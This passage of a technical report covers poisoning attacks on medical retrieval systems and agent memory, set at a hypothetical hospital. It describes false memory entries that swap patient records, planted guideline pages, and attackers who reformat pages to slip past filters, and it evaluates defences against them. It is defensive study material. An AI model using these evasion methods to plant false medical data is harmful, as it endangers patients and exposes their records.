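Six genuine entries were enough to stop most attacks when the agent retrieved three entries at a time. Two of the six were about the targeted patient, so they could make up two of the three entries retrieved.

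With Llama, the system still accepted almost every false entry, but the agent didn't act on them. The results for five and ten entries suggest that changing the settings could lead it to do so. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which settings that save and retrieve more memories improve an agent's work but also expose it to more poisoning.

The increase at ten may partly result from the small memory. In those runs the attacker asked four questions, and four attack entries plus six genuine ones make ten, so the agent may have received the whole memory. That would not happen in a hospital with thousands of entries.

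Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real healthcare system with millions of records. This may be too optimistic, because the total number of entries matters less than how many closely match the question. Dong and colleagues tested three pairs in each database. They varied the number of questions from other users, none about the targeted patient or drug, and measured how often the agent followed the false link.

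| Questions from other users | Swapped patients, MIMIC-III | Swapped drugs, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% |

Patient swaps became much less effective as the memory filled, but drug swaps did not. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar for all patients, so genuine entries about other patients compete with the false ones. A patient admitted to Northmere this morning has no earlier entries, and if a question about that patient is unusual, there may be no similar entries about other patients to compete with a false one.

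It is hard to tell how much protection comes from entries about the same patient. Dong and colleagues used 15 attack questions per pair, while Sunil and colleagues used two or four, and the studies measured similarity differently. The database in the January study is also uncertain, because the abstract names MIMIC-III but the patient numbers are in eICU's format.

### Whether software can recognize a false entry

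Sunil and colleagues also tested a defence that gives each proposed entry a trust score from 0 to 1 and saves only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed entries, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 of 151, including 54 attacks. Every saved entry had a perfect score, so a second check at retrieval would have let them all through. The score also depended partly on the dataset's answer key, which a working hospital does not have.

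A-MemGuard, another defence, checks for disagreement among lines of reasoning drawn from related memories. In a small test reported in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), it caught 7 of 14 planted entries but also blocked 8 of 10 genuine ones.

Dong and colleagues got better results with a narrower filter. They had GPT-4o flag questions suggesting that one patient's data was under another's name, and it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III. They consider the filter limited because it caught nothing on shopping and general-knowledge agents, but that matters little to a hospital with one kind of agent to protect.

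False alarms are a more serious concern. Dong and colleagues reported them only for a broader filter, which flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III. Hospitals also merge duplicate records, so a statement that one patient number has replaced another may be true. The filter should send such statements to someone who can check the patient register.

### Two swapped patients at Northmere

Suppose Reil takes orvexaban and Quell takes no blood thinner. Someone with an ordinary staff account has caused the shared memory to link Reil's number, N-204, to Quell's record, N-731. Before operating on Reil, Mara Lind asks which blood thinners patient N-204 takes. The agent retrieves the false entry, searches under N-731 and answers "None".

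Lind may now operate while orvexaban is still in Reil's blood, and he could bleed heavily. If she asks for his full history, she will also read about Quell's psychiatric treatment, which she has no reason to see. Unlike the planted note about Reil's kidneys, this is a leak of the hospital's own data. Quell's own doctors still get correct answers about her, so they are unlikely to notice. The reviewer should record the disclosure separately, since a scale that grades harm to patients' health would not capture it.

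Comparing patient numbers before showing the answer would stop it.

| Where the number appears | Patient |
|---|---|
| Chart open on Lind's screen | N-204 |
| Lind's question | N-204 |
| Search written by the agent | N-731 |
| Records returned | N-731 |

Ordinary software should make this comparison, because the false entry could also mislead the language model if it checked its own work. Some databases give each hospital stay its own number, so the software has to trace every returned record back to a patient through the register rather than just look for "N-204" in the code. It also has to compare drug codes, or it would miss a drug swap. Questions about groups of patients need a different rule.

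### False rows and ordinary mix-ups

Someone who can edit the patient database, or a system that feeds it, could instead add a false row, such as a laboratory result under Reil's own number that suggests severe kidney disease. Everyone who opens his chart will see it, whether or not they use the agent. Comparing patient numbers won't catch the false row, because it carries his number, N-204. Clearing the agent's memory won't remove it either.

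A false memory can also lead an agent to write a false row in the patient records. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents that can create medication orders, referrals and appointments as well as read records. If Northmere's agent could create orders, it might put one meant for Reil in Quell's chart. The swap would endanger both patients, and deleting the memory entry would not cancel the order.

Ordinary mix-ups can look the same as planted data to a clinician. Someone opens the wrong chart, puts the wrong label on a blood sample or merges the records of two people with similar names. Hospitals already have checks for these errors, but each check covers only part of the path from the patient to the AI system's answer.

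| Cause | Existing check most likely to catch it | Check that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry in the agent's memory | Opening the patient's chart directly | The log of database changes |
| False row in the database | The log of changes, or the laboratory's or pharmacy's own records | Opening the chart directly |
| Wrong chart opened | The name and date of birth at the top of the chart | The log of database changes |
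| Wrong label on a blood sample | Comparison with the patient's earlier results, or a repeat test | The laboratory's own records |
| Two people's records merged | A review of recent merges, or a conflict between dates of birth | A comparison of patient numbers |

Before the operation, a nurse can check the wristband to confirm that the man on the table is Tomas Reil, but that check can't show whether the answer Lind read an hour earlier was about him.

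To find the cause of a wrong history, Northmere's reviewer can run the same removal test used for a suspect document, again in the isolated copy. The reviewer removes only the suspected memory entries, because switching off the whole memory could change the answer for other reasons. If the error remains, the reviewer compares the chart with the laboratory and pharmacy records.

### A checklist for the agent's memory

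- Separate the memories of different users. The strictest version gives each user a private memory, but it also discards useful examples. In *SAFE-Mem*, full isolation removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. The ownership check on patient numbers removed only 2.0% and still stopped every search for the wrong patient from running. Neither approach helps if an attacker takes over the victim's account.

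- Test the separation. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, express the rule as R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}. When user π asks question q, every entry R that the system retrieves from memory M must be one that π may read. Written rules are not enough. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that let an agent fetch another group's entry by its number, against the documented rules, until a test exposed the fault. Northmere can adapt the method of *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which gives each test user invented private facts and checks whether any reach another user's memory.

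- Read patient identifiers from the source record. The agent should take the patient number from the open chart or the register each time, and never from an old example. Removing identifiers from saved questions is not sufficient if they remain in the code. When Yang and colleagues cleaned the text of new entries but left parts of the code unchanged, harmless conventions still altered 41% of runs on MIMIC-III and 33% on eICU.

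- Consider a memory that contains methods and no patients. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, built one from simulated sessions, with general rules in place of patient numbers. It raised one model's success rate by 22.67 percentage points on a test with simulated patient records. The researchers removed the identifiers to make the rules reusable, so a hospital would still have to test the design against attacks. A false rule about a drug, for example, needs no patient number.

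- Log who wrote what. Each entry needs the account, the time, the original question and any earlier entries that the agent used. The owner's name must also survive summarizing. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a fault in which software extracted a fact from one user's private entry and saved it without an owner, making it visible to everyone. The developers found it before it affected outside users, and the repair took one line of code.

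- Let entries expire. A limit of 30 days, for instance, restricts how long a forgotten false entry can cause harm. The period should start when someone writes the entry, because a rule that keeps frequently used entries could preserve a successful attack. Lind's question creates a further problem. If the system saves her exchange, the false link gets a new entry with a later date. New entries should therefore expire no later than the entries they relied on. Expiry does little against an attacker who acts just before the victim asks, as Dong and colleagues point out, so the check on patient numbers has to run every time.

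## Screening documents and limiting their influence on answers

The checks on an agent's memory depend on knowing which account and patient each entry belongs to. Many documents in an ordinary knowledge base have no such record, and most aren't about a patient. Northmere has to decide whether to index each of these documents, and then how much any one indexed document may influence an answer.

### Controlling sources

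Northmere's shared folder still accepts files from hundreds of staff accounts without review, and search software doesn't usually prevent this. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that FAISS, a library for searching embeddings, doesn't track who owns a document or who may add one. The system around it has to enforce rules on ownership and access.

Northmere can use four controls, each with its own cost.

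| Control | Cost in freshness | Cost in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of sources | A new source waits until someone approves it | Subjects outside the list have no source at all |
| Recorded origin for every document | Very little | Old files of unknown origin may have to go |
| Review before indexing | Every document waits for a reviewer | Documents that nobody has time to review stay out |
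| Separate stores for reviewed and open material | New material is available at once, but only in the open store | Little, if the assistant can search both |

An approved list works best when it names individual documents, not publishers. An entry for "PubMed" would let in the *Cureus* article that presented bixonimania as real, and an entry for university websites would let in the PDF files that scammers hide there. An entry for a specific edition of a guideline lets in only that document. But a narrow list leaves more data voids, where the assistant has to decline to answer or rely on what the model learned in training.

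To record a document's origin, the system stores who added it, when, and where the original is. It can also store a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is edited, so that software can send every edited document back for review. A small edit barely changes how search software represents a document. Mohanty and colleagues describe earlier research on insiders who change one number in a genuine document. The embeddings before and after the change had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so no detector that relies on embeddings would have detected the change.

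The remedy in that research was to extract the numbers and compare them with several other sources and a calendar of expected updates. Northmere could keep a similar register for doses and intervals. If the register gives 48 hours for orvexaban and the guideline's next revision is due in March, a page that gives 12 hours in December needs an explanation.

Suppose Northmere's staff upload 60 documents a week and a clinician needs 15 minutes to review each. That takes 15 hours a week, and if she reviews only on Mondays and Thursdays, a document can wait four days. A drug recall can't wait that long, so the hospital needs a faster route for urgent notices. An attacker would probably choose that route, since it is easy to make a planted page look like an urgent update. Whoever approves an urgent notice should therefore confirm it with the issuer, using contact details the hospital already has.

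With separate stores, the assistant can search the reviewed material first and turn to the open material only if nothing there matches well, for example if no chunk scores above 0.70. The orvexaban guideline scores 0.84, so the assistant doesn't search the open store, where a page may have been planted. For the question about zelquorin, no chunk in the reviewed store scores above 0.52, so the assistant searches the open store, where a planted page may be the only one on the subject. Separate stores therefore protect well-covered subjects but do little in a data void. For those questions, Northmere could show links to the open material for staff to read themselves, without letting the model write an answer from it.

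### Comparing a new document with known clean ones

Software can help decide which documents a person should check first. Xian and colleagues designed a detector for operators who collect documents from public websites. The operator first chooses the questions to protect and gathers clean documents that answer them, called the anchor set. The detector then measures how unusual a new document's embedding is compared with the anchors:

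s(X) = (X − μ)ᵀ Σᵦ⁻¹ (X − μ)

Σᵦ = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I

X is the embedding of the new document, μ is the average embedding of the anchors, and S is the anchors' covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and which directions vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the document's squared distance from μ, adjusted for this variation. A document far from the average gets a lower score if the anchors vary a lot in that direction than if they vary little.

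The second line regularises S, which means adjusting it to make the calculation stable. It mixes S with a simpler matrix whose variance in every direction equals the average variance in S. Tr(S) is the sum of the variances, d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the proportions. Without this step, a hospital with 500 anchors and 1,024-dimensional embeddings could not invert S.

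A two-dimensional example shows both effects. Suppose the anchors have a variance of 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second.

| Document's position relative to the average | Ordinary distance | Score without regularisation | Score with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 9 ÷ 3.625 = 2.48 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16 | 4 ÷ 0.625 = 6.40 |

The second document is closer to the average but much more unusual. A larger β makes the two scores more alike, which helps explain why detection in the experiments fell from 99% at β = 0.001 to 95–98% at β = 0.2.

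According to Xian and colleagues, planted documents stand out because they stay close in embedding space to the question they copy, while genuine documents tend to be nearly perpendicular to it. The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of the anchors. It caught more than 98% of the planted documents in the medical tests and more than 95% of the texts from PoisonedRAG. A simpler test based on embedding length caught fewer than 50% with MedCPT and SPECTER but more than 95% with Contriever, perhaps because Contriever gives longer documents longer embeddings.

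Xian and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew about the detector. The documents they planted all began with a complete question, which makes them unusual. A copy of a genuine page with one sentence changed would probably look much more like the anchors. The check should add little delay, since the system has to compute every embedding anyway and can run the check before anyone asks a question. Its main drawback is the number of genuine documents it flags.

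### Why a 98% detector can produce mostly false alarms

By design, 5% of the anchors score above the threshold. If other clean documents resemble the anchors, the detector will flag about 5% of those too. The share of flagged documents that are really planted is

(planted × detection rate) ÷ (planted × detection rate + clean × false-alarm rate)

In a collection of 2 million documents with five planted ones, the detector would catch all or nearly all of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. About one in 20,000 flagged documents would be planted. At two minutes each, checking every flagged document would take about 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

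Removing every flagged document automatically would be worse. It would delete 5% of the knowledge base to get rid of five pages, and the deleted documents would be those least like the anchors. Many of these would probably be about rare diseases and other subjects that the anchor set covers poorly, so the clean-up could create new data voids. For the same reason, a collection more varied than its anchors would probably lose more than 5%.

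A threshold at the 99.9th percentile would cut the false alarms to about 2,000. But an operator would need thousands of anchors to estimate it reliably, and Xian and colleagues report no detection rate at that threshold.

The same false-alarm rate is easier to manage when the detector checks fewer documents.

| Where the detector runs | Clean documents checked | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
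| Whole collection, once | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Northmere's new uploads | 60 a week | 3 a week |
| Top three documents for each of 2,000 questions | 6,000 a month | 300 a month |

Three false alarms a week are no burden to a clinician who already reviews every upload, and she can use the score to decide which documents to read most carefully. Using the detector on search results is more disruptive because, if the false alarms are independent, about 14% of questions would lose at least one genuine document from the top three (1 − 0.95³).

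### Filtering by the wording

Other filters examine the text itself. Perplexity measures how predictable a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | earlier words))

Here n is the number of words or tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each one. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Text that an attacker has altered token by token often reads like gibberish and has a high perplexity, so a filter can remove it.

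A perplexity filter flags text that is hard for a language model to predict, so fluent texts written by a language model pass easily. Mohanty and colleagues cite a test of such a filter on PoisonedRAG's texts. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO. Guessing gives 0.5, so the filter usually rated the planted text as less suspicious. Reversing it to flag unusually predictable text would have given 0.75 and 0.88 in this test, but it would also flag carefully edited guidelines, and an attacker could evade it by adding a few spelling mistakes.

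These attackers had made no special effort to evade the filter, so it would be unlikely to do better against attackers who knew about it. The filter requires running a language model once over each document. In a hospital, it would probably also remove legitimate tables, drug lists and nursing notes full of abbreviations, because their text is hard to predict.

Two other simple defences did little. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing because the attacker had generated every text separately. When the system reworded users' questions before searching, 79% to 93% of the attacks still succeeded.

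*RAGSentinel* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures: attackers design their texts to be relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that checks only surface features relies on features the attacker controls.

A newer filter looks for texts that concentrate too heavily on one question and answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published two versions that August. In the first, FilterRAG, a small language model answers the question from each retrieved text separately. Software then counts the words in the text that resemble words in the question or that answer:

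density = (occurrences of matching words) ÷ (number of different words in the text)

FilterRAG discards texts with a density of 0.2 or more. If a planted page has 40 different words and its matching words occur 12 times, its density is 0.30, so the filter removes it. A guideline chunk with 150 different words and 18 matches has a density of 0.12, so the filter keeps it. But it would also discard a chunk containing only "Stop orvexaban 48 hours before surgery", because every word matches and the density is 1. Short, clear clinical instructions may therefore be the genuine texts that the filter is most likely to discard.

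The second version, ML-FilterRAG, uses a small classifier that combines the density with perplexity and two other measures. The table shows how often GPT-4o answered correctly.

| Question set | No planted texts | Planted texts, no filter | FilterRAG | ML-FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.7% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| MS-MARCO | 86.7% | 12.8% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| Natural Questions | 83.1% | 11.8% | 77.3% | 80.3% |

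With either filter, the attack success rate was between 3% and 9%. The rate was 2% to 9% even when the researchers planted nothing, probably because their software counted any response containing the false answer's wording as a success. Some of the successes recorded with the filters are therefore likely scoring errors.

Edemacu and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls by at most 0.2% compared with a clean system, but 0.2 percentage points is the smallest loss in their table. For FilterRAG, accuracy falls by 8.7 points with GPT-4o on HotpotQA and by 12.9 points with Llama 3.

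Results also depend heavily on the threshold. These figures are for GPT-4 on MS-MARCO.

| FilterRAG threshold | Planted share of the texts passed on | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 28.0% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter removed nearly all the planted texts but also so many genuine ones that more than a third of the answers were wrong. A hospital would have to find its own threshold, using documents as short and dense as its guidelines.

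The researchers tested the filters only on PoisonedRAG's texts, with two planted and two clean candidates for every question, so the results don't measure how many genuine documents the filters would remove from an ordinary search. They trained the second filter on texts that GPT-4o had written to imitate the originals, so its training data closely resembled the test texts. They did not test either filter against an attacker who knew about it. Both filters need an extra model call for every candidate, and the researchers did not measure the delay this adds.

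### Reading the model's activations

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) examines the language model's activations instead of the wording of the documents. Activations are the thousands of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes its input. The researchers recorded them for the last input token, just before the model began its answer, both when it went on to give the attacker's answer and when it answered correctly from accurate texts.

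They then trained a second, smaller network to place recordings of the same kind close together and those of different kinds far apart. The detector gives each new answer the label of the most similar of 100 labelled examples.

RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers across five models and three question sets. It wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of the correct ones. When only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, which is the more likely situation at Northmere, it still caught 97.0% to 98.9% of the poisoned answers. The check takes about 0.002 seconds, a negligible delay, and leaves the answer unchanged.

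Base rates are less of a problem here than in screening whole collections because the detector checks only the answers people have asked for. Suppose planted pages change 10 of Northmere's 2,000 monthly answers. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would flag about 30 answers, about 10 of them poisoned. At 7%, it would flag about 150, including the same 10.

The detector needs access to the model's activations. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but one that uses a commercial model over the internet generally doesn't, so the model's supplier would have to run the check. All five models tested were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the newest was Llama 3. Tan and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who adapted to it, though they acknowledge that publishing their code may encourage such attacks.

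It is also unclear what the detector has learned to recognize. The training examples contrasted false answers from planted texts with correct answers from accurate ones. They did not include false answers from unintentional errors, or correct answers that the model gave despite a planted text. A hospital would have to test both cases, since the detector could misclassify either.

### One answer from each document

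A different approach limits the influence of any planted documents that reach the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. A planted passage can then affect only the answer from its own group.

Answers that use different words for the same thing, such as "48 hours" and "two days", are hard to combine. Xiang's team tested two methods. One extracts keywords from every answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords without seeing the passages again. The other combines the groups' predictions for each next token. Each prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, which limits how much any one group can add to the total.

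Counting votes for a few questions at Northmere shows when this protects the answer. The assistant retrieves five documents and treats each as a separate group.

| Question | Documents that give the correct answer | Planted documents | Documents that give no answer | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orvexaban, one planted page | 3 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| Orvexaban, three planted pages | 2 | 3 | 0 | False |
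| New drug with one genuine source | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| Zelquorin, with no genuine source | 0 | 1 | 4 | False |

In the last row, four of the five documents are clean and the vote still fails, because none of the four addresses the question. What matters is how many clean documents contain the answer. If c documents in the top five originally give the correct answer, and p planted pages push out p of them in the worst case, the correct answer keeps its majority only if

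c − p > p

Withstanding one planted page therefore requires at least three genuine sources that contain the answer, and withstanding two requires five. Most of the ordinary searches checked in the CorruptRAG paper would not return enough genuine sources.

Northmere could require at least two documents to support an answer before the assistant gives it. The assistant would then decline the zelquorin question, and an attacker would need to plant two pages. But the assistant would also decline questions about a rare disease covered by only one excellent guideline. Any such rule must count chunks from the same file as one source, since otherwise one long planted document could outweigh the guideline by itself.

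RobustRAG is the only defence described so far with a guarantee against attackers who know how it works. Its definition of robustness is

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that the attacker could cause

where M scores the response against the correct answer a, and τ is the lowest possible score. The attacker may know the model, the documents, the question and the defence, and may give the planted passages any content and rank. The guarantee covers only a limited number of planted passages, and the main tests allowed one among ten.

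On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, its answer was provably correct under any permitted attack. It did better than this guarantee against known attacks, cutting their success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

Processing passages in separate groups requires extra model calls. With one passage per group, ten passages require ten calls, and the keyword method adds one more. The calls can run at the same time, which may shorten the delay. Separation can also lose information. If one group contains the interval for patients with kidney disease and another contains Tomas Reil's test results, neither has everything needed to answer a question about him. *ReliabilityRAG* reports that earlier defences of this type also had difficulty with long answers.

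Sending the same documents to several models doesn't provide the same protection. Mohanty and colleagues had three models from different companies vote after reading the same retrieved text. When all the text was planted, the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time, and the models' agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they had read the same false evidence.

The researchers expected their defence to work as long as planted text made up less than half of what the models read. In their measurements, the limit was about 21%, 25% or 56%, depending on the collection. The attack succeeded for 13% of questions when one of five documents was planted, and for 42% when two were.

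Northmere could also weight the votes by source. *ReliabilityRAG* gives priority to more reliable documents and, under certain assumptions, offers guarantees against a limited number of planted ones. If a reviewed guideline counts for three votes and an ordinary upload for one, a single guideline can outvote two planted uploads. The weights should come from the hospital's own record of who reviewed a document, not from the document's rank or date, which Xiang and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate. Weighting would also make mistakes in review more harmful, because a planted page that got through review would count for three votes.

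A model may need some knowledge of a subject to judge documents about it. Tan, Zheng and colleagues report in *PRA-RAG* that existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved content. In medicine, such content includes new drugs and local hospital procedures, which are also the main reason for using retrieval.

### Deciding when to trust the evidence

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined several of these approaches for clinical questions in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, the paper with the subtly false passages discussed earlier. Their system, Med-TrustRouter, decides for each question whether to use the retrieved evidence or ignore it.

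They first built a benchmark of 4,445 false texts based on medical exam questions. Some were passages that cited an outdated guideline, confused similar diseases, reversed a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) or used selective evidence to support a wrong option. Others were faulty chains of reasoning that contained a plausible error, settled on an answer too early or abandoned the correct one. Automatic checks and a vote by three model judges removed texts that were too obviously wrong. The faulty reasoning cut accuracy from 86.2% to 59.1%, a smaller drop than the false passages caused.

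A medically trained reviewer, who had no other role in the study, examined 196 of the texts. The reviewer found 93.9% at least partly plausible, subtle and supportive of a wrong answer, but only 33.2% fully met all three conditions. Thirteen texts supported the correct answer. The reviewer rated the error as hard to spot in 93% of the reversed contraindications and in none of the outdated guidelines. These are only one person's ratings, but Northmere's clinicians may need more help spotting reversed contraindications than outdated guidelines.

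Med-TrustRouter produces five candidate answers to each question:

- The main model answers from the question alone.
- It answers using the retrieved passage.
- It reviews a chain of reasoning and answers again.
- A model from another developer checks the direct answer without seeing the evidence.
- The main model reconciles the passage with its own knowledge, as AstuteRAG does.

A judge model also rates whether the evidence is trustworthy, relevant and sufficient. From these ratings and the agreement among the candidates, a small statistical model estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. It then scores each one:

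score = (estimated gain over the direct answer) − 0.25 × (uncertainty of the estimate)

The system keeps the direct answer unless another answer's score is at least 0.02 higher and at least −0.05, and its uncertainty is no more than 0.30. Suppose the direct answer has an estimated 70% chance of being correct and an uncertainty of 0.04, so its score is −0.01. An answer from the passage with an estimated 78% chance of being correct and an uncertainty of 0.10 scores 0.08 − 0.025 = 0.055, so it replaces the direct answer. If its uncertainty were 0.35, the system would keep the direct answer.

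There is one exception. If the judge marks the evidence as trustworthy, the system chooses between the second and third candidates without this test.

The table compares accuracy on exam questions with false passages, on PubMedQA questions with useful research abstracts, and across all seven question sets.

| Method | False passages | Useful abstracts | Average of seven sets | Worst of seven sets |
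|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no evidence | 86.4% | 48.1% | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 54.7% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 21.7% |
| RobustRAG | 80.9% | 49.8% | 65.5% | 40.2% |
| AstuteRAG | 91.1% | 54.8% | 76.3% | 54.8% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 70.5% | 78.9% | 69.2% |

Ignoring the retrieved evidence was safe on the exam questions but failed badly on PubMedQA. Ordinary retrieval had the opposite problem. AstuteRAG, which accepts many invented updates in other tests, resisted the false passages but also rejected useful abstracts. RobustRAG did poorly, probably because it needs clean passages to outnumber false ones, and the benchmark supplies only one passage or chain of reasoning per question.

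Med-TrustRouter's advantage is in its worst-case results. Its average lead over InstructRAG, a method that trains or prompts a model to explain which evidence it is using, is small enough to be due to chance. A simple vote among the five candidate answers averaged 75.8%, with a worst result of 59.8%, so most of the benefit came from choosing among the answers rather than generating more.

The fallback that Zhang and colleagues call "do no harm" makes harm less frequent but does not prevent it. On the four sets with false texts, the system replaced between 4.0% and 12.9% of the correct direct answers with wrong ones. The fallback also depends on the model's own knowledge, and on PubMedQA the direct answer was wrong more than half the time. A model that has never encountered orvexaban would be guessing, so for new drugs and local rules Northmere should have the assistant decline to answer and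 show the reviewed guideline.

The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the system. When they randomly reversed some of the judge's ratings, accuracy fell gradually, but an attacker would aim for one particular error, not random ones. A planted page that the judge rates as trustworthy avoids the safety test altogether. The judge rated about 93% to 94% of passages correctly, but this check compared genuine abstracts from PubMedQA with false passages written for exam questions. It is unclear how well the judge would separate true and false passages about the same question.

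The system averaged 5.81 model calls per question. The researchers estimate that it costs $6.94 per 1,000 questions, about eight times as much as direct answers. They didn't report the delay in seconds. A hospital also needs a set of questions with known answers to train the statistical model. The researchers also hid the multiple-choice options and scored 282 free-text answers. The system averaged 80.6%, compared with 78.8% for direct answers, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on having options to choose from.

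### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Tests of a defence can be very misleading if the attacker doesn't know about it. Mohanty and colleagues built a system with three layers: a filter for new documents, a ranking that gives more weight to trusted sources, and the vote by three models. Against PoisonedRAG's original texts, the system cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%.

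The researchers then played an attacker who had read the description of their filter. They changed only the documents' formatting, not the false claims. All 500 documents got past the filter, and the other two layers did not make up for it. The attack succeeded for 62% of questions, compared with 56% in a system with no defence. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%. The attacker needed no special computing power and no access to the retriever.

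Cui and Liu (2026) note in *Needle-in-RAG* that filters and voting get weaker against attackers who adapt, and can reduce quality or add delay. Their own method traces a wrong answer to its source afterwards.

Northmere's reviewer can repeat this kind of test in the isolated copy, using the 40 invented drugs. One colleague writes the usual test pages. A second colleague receives the filter's settings and rewrites the pages to get past the filter, keeping the invented claims. The reviewer runs the same 200 trials with each set, and also measures accuracy on the clean copy and the average delay. These results are invented.

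| System | False answers, usual pages | False answers, informed pages | Correct answers on the clean copy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 of 200 | 43 of 200 | 186 of 200 | 2.1 seconds |
| Filter on search results | 8 of 200 | 38 of 200 | 177 of 200 | 3.4 seconds |
| Reviewed store only | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 171 of 200 | 2.0 seconds |

If tested only on the usual pages, the filter would seem to prevent more than four-fifths of the false answers. On the informed colleague's pages, it prevents only five of 43, loses nine correct answers and adds more than a second of waiting per question. The reviewed store does better here because none of the test pages passed review, but it loses 15 correct answers because some drugs are covered only in open material. To find out how well the review works, the reviewer should tell the clinicians who approve uploads that a training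 batch will contain some false pages, then mix in a few of the informed colleague's.

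## Tracing and removing planted content, and the legal duties that follow

Suppose a planted page gets past Northmere's reviewers, and Mara Lind reports that the assistant told her to stop orvexaban 12 hours before surgery. Deleting the page at once would protect the next patient, but it could also make it much harder to find out who else received the advice. The reviewer can avoid this by working in the following order:

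1. Save the question, the answer, the retrieved documents and the version of the index.
2. Hide the suspect page from the live assistant without destroying it, and warn staff.
3. Find the text that caused the answer.
4. Find everyone else who received it.
5. Remove the text and every copy of it.
6. Ask the same questions again.

The first two steps should take minutes. The order of the steps is based on how retrieval works, because there is little evidence about which responses reduce harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. It did not assess whether anyone had carried out the responses or whether they worked.

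### Saving the evidence

Northmere's index changes every morning, so the same question may retrieve different chunks next week. The reviewer therefore needs a saved copy of the index as it was when Lind asked, or at least a log of what the model received.

For every question, Cui and Liu have the system log the ranked chunks with their identifiers, the chunks that reached the model and their positions in the prompt, the full prompt, and the answer. Northmere should also log any rewording of the question, the model's version and any agent memories used. Logging requires no extra model calls. The log will contain patients' details, so it needs the same access controls as their records.

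### Finding the words responsible

Removing a document and repeating the query can show which document caused a false answer, but not which sentence. That is enough if the whole document is false. If someone has changed one number in a genuine 40-page guideline, the reviewer needs to find that number to correct the guideline instead of discarding it.

Cui and Liu's method works on the saved prompt. It masks part of the retrieved text, sends the prompt to the model again and checks whether the false answer disappears:

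1. It finds the highest-ranked chunk that contains the false answer and masks only those words.
2. If that fails, it masks up to five chunks, one at a time, and selects the one whose absence weakens the false answer most.
3. Within that chunk, it tests up to five sentences and then up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It shortens the best phrase in up to six steps, stopping at four characters.

If the model then gives another false answer, the method starts again, for up to three rounds. In Lind's case, the first step would probably be enough, because masking "12 hours" in the planted page leaves the model with only the two genuine chunks, which give 48 hours. The method needs no access to the model's internal values, so it also works with commercial models.

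The researchers tested it with five attacks, six language models and two question sets. Its average F1 score for marking the right characters ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. Against the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, 11% and 17% of the characters it marked were outside the span the researchers counted as responsible. For RAGForensics, an earlier method that flags whole chunks, the figures were 93% and 76%.

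That comparison probably favours the new method. PoisonedRAG's texts are entirely planted, so flagging a whole planted chunk should not count as 93% wrong. Judging by the figures, the researchers' answer key seems to include only the few words that state the false answer, which are also the words the method looks for first. At Northmere, the method might mark "12 hours" and miss an invented endorsement in the next sentence. The reviewer should start reading at the marked words, but still remove the whole page if all of it is false.

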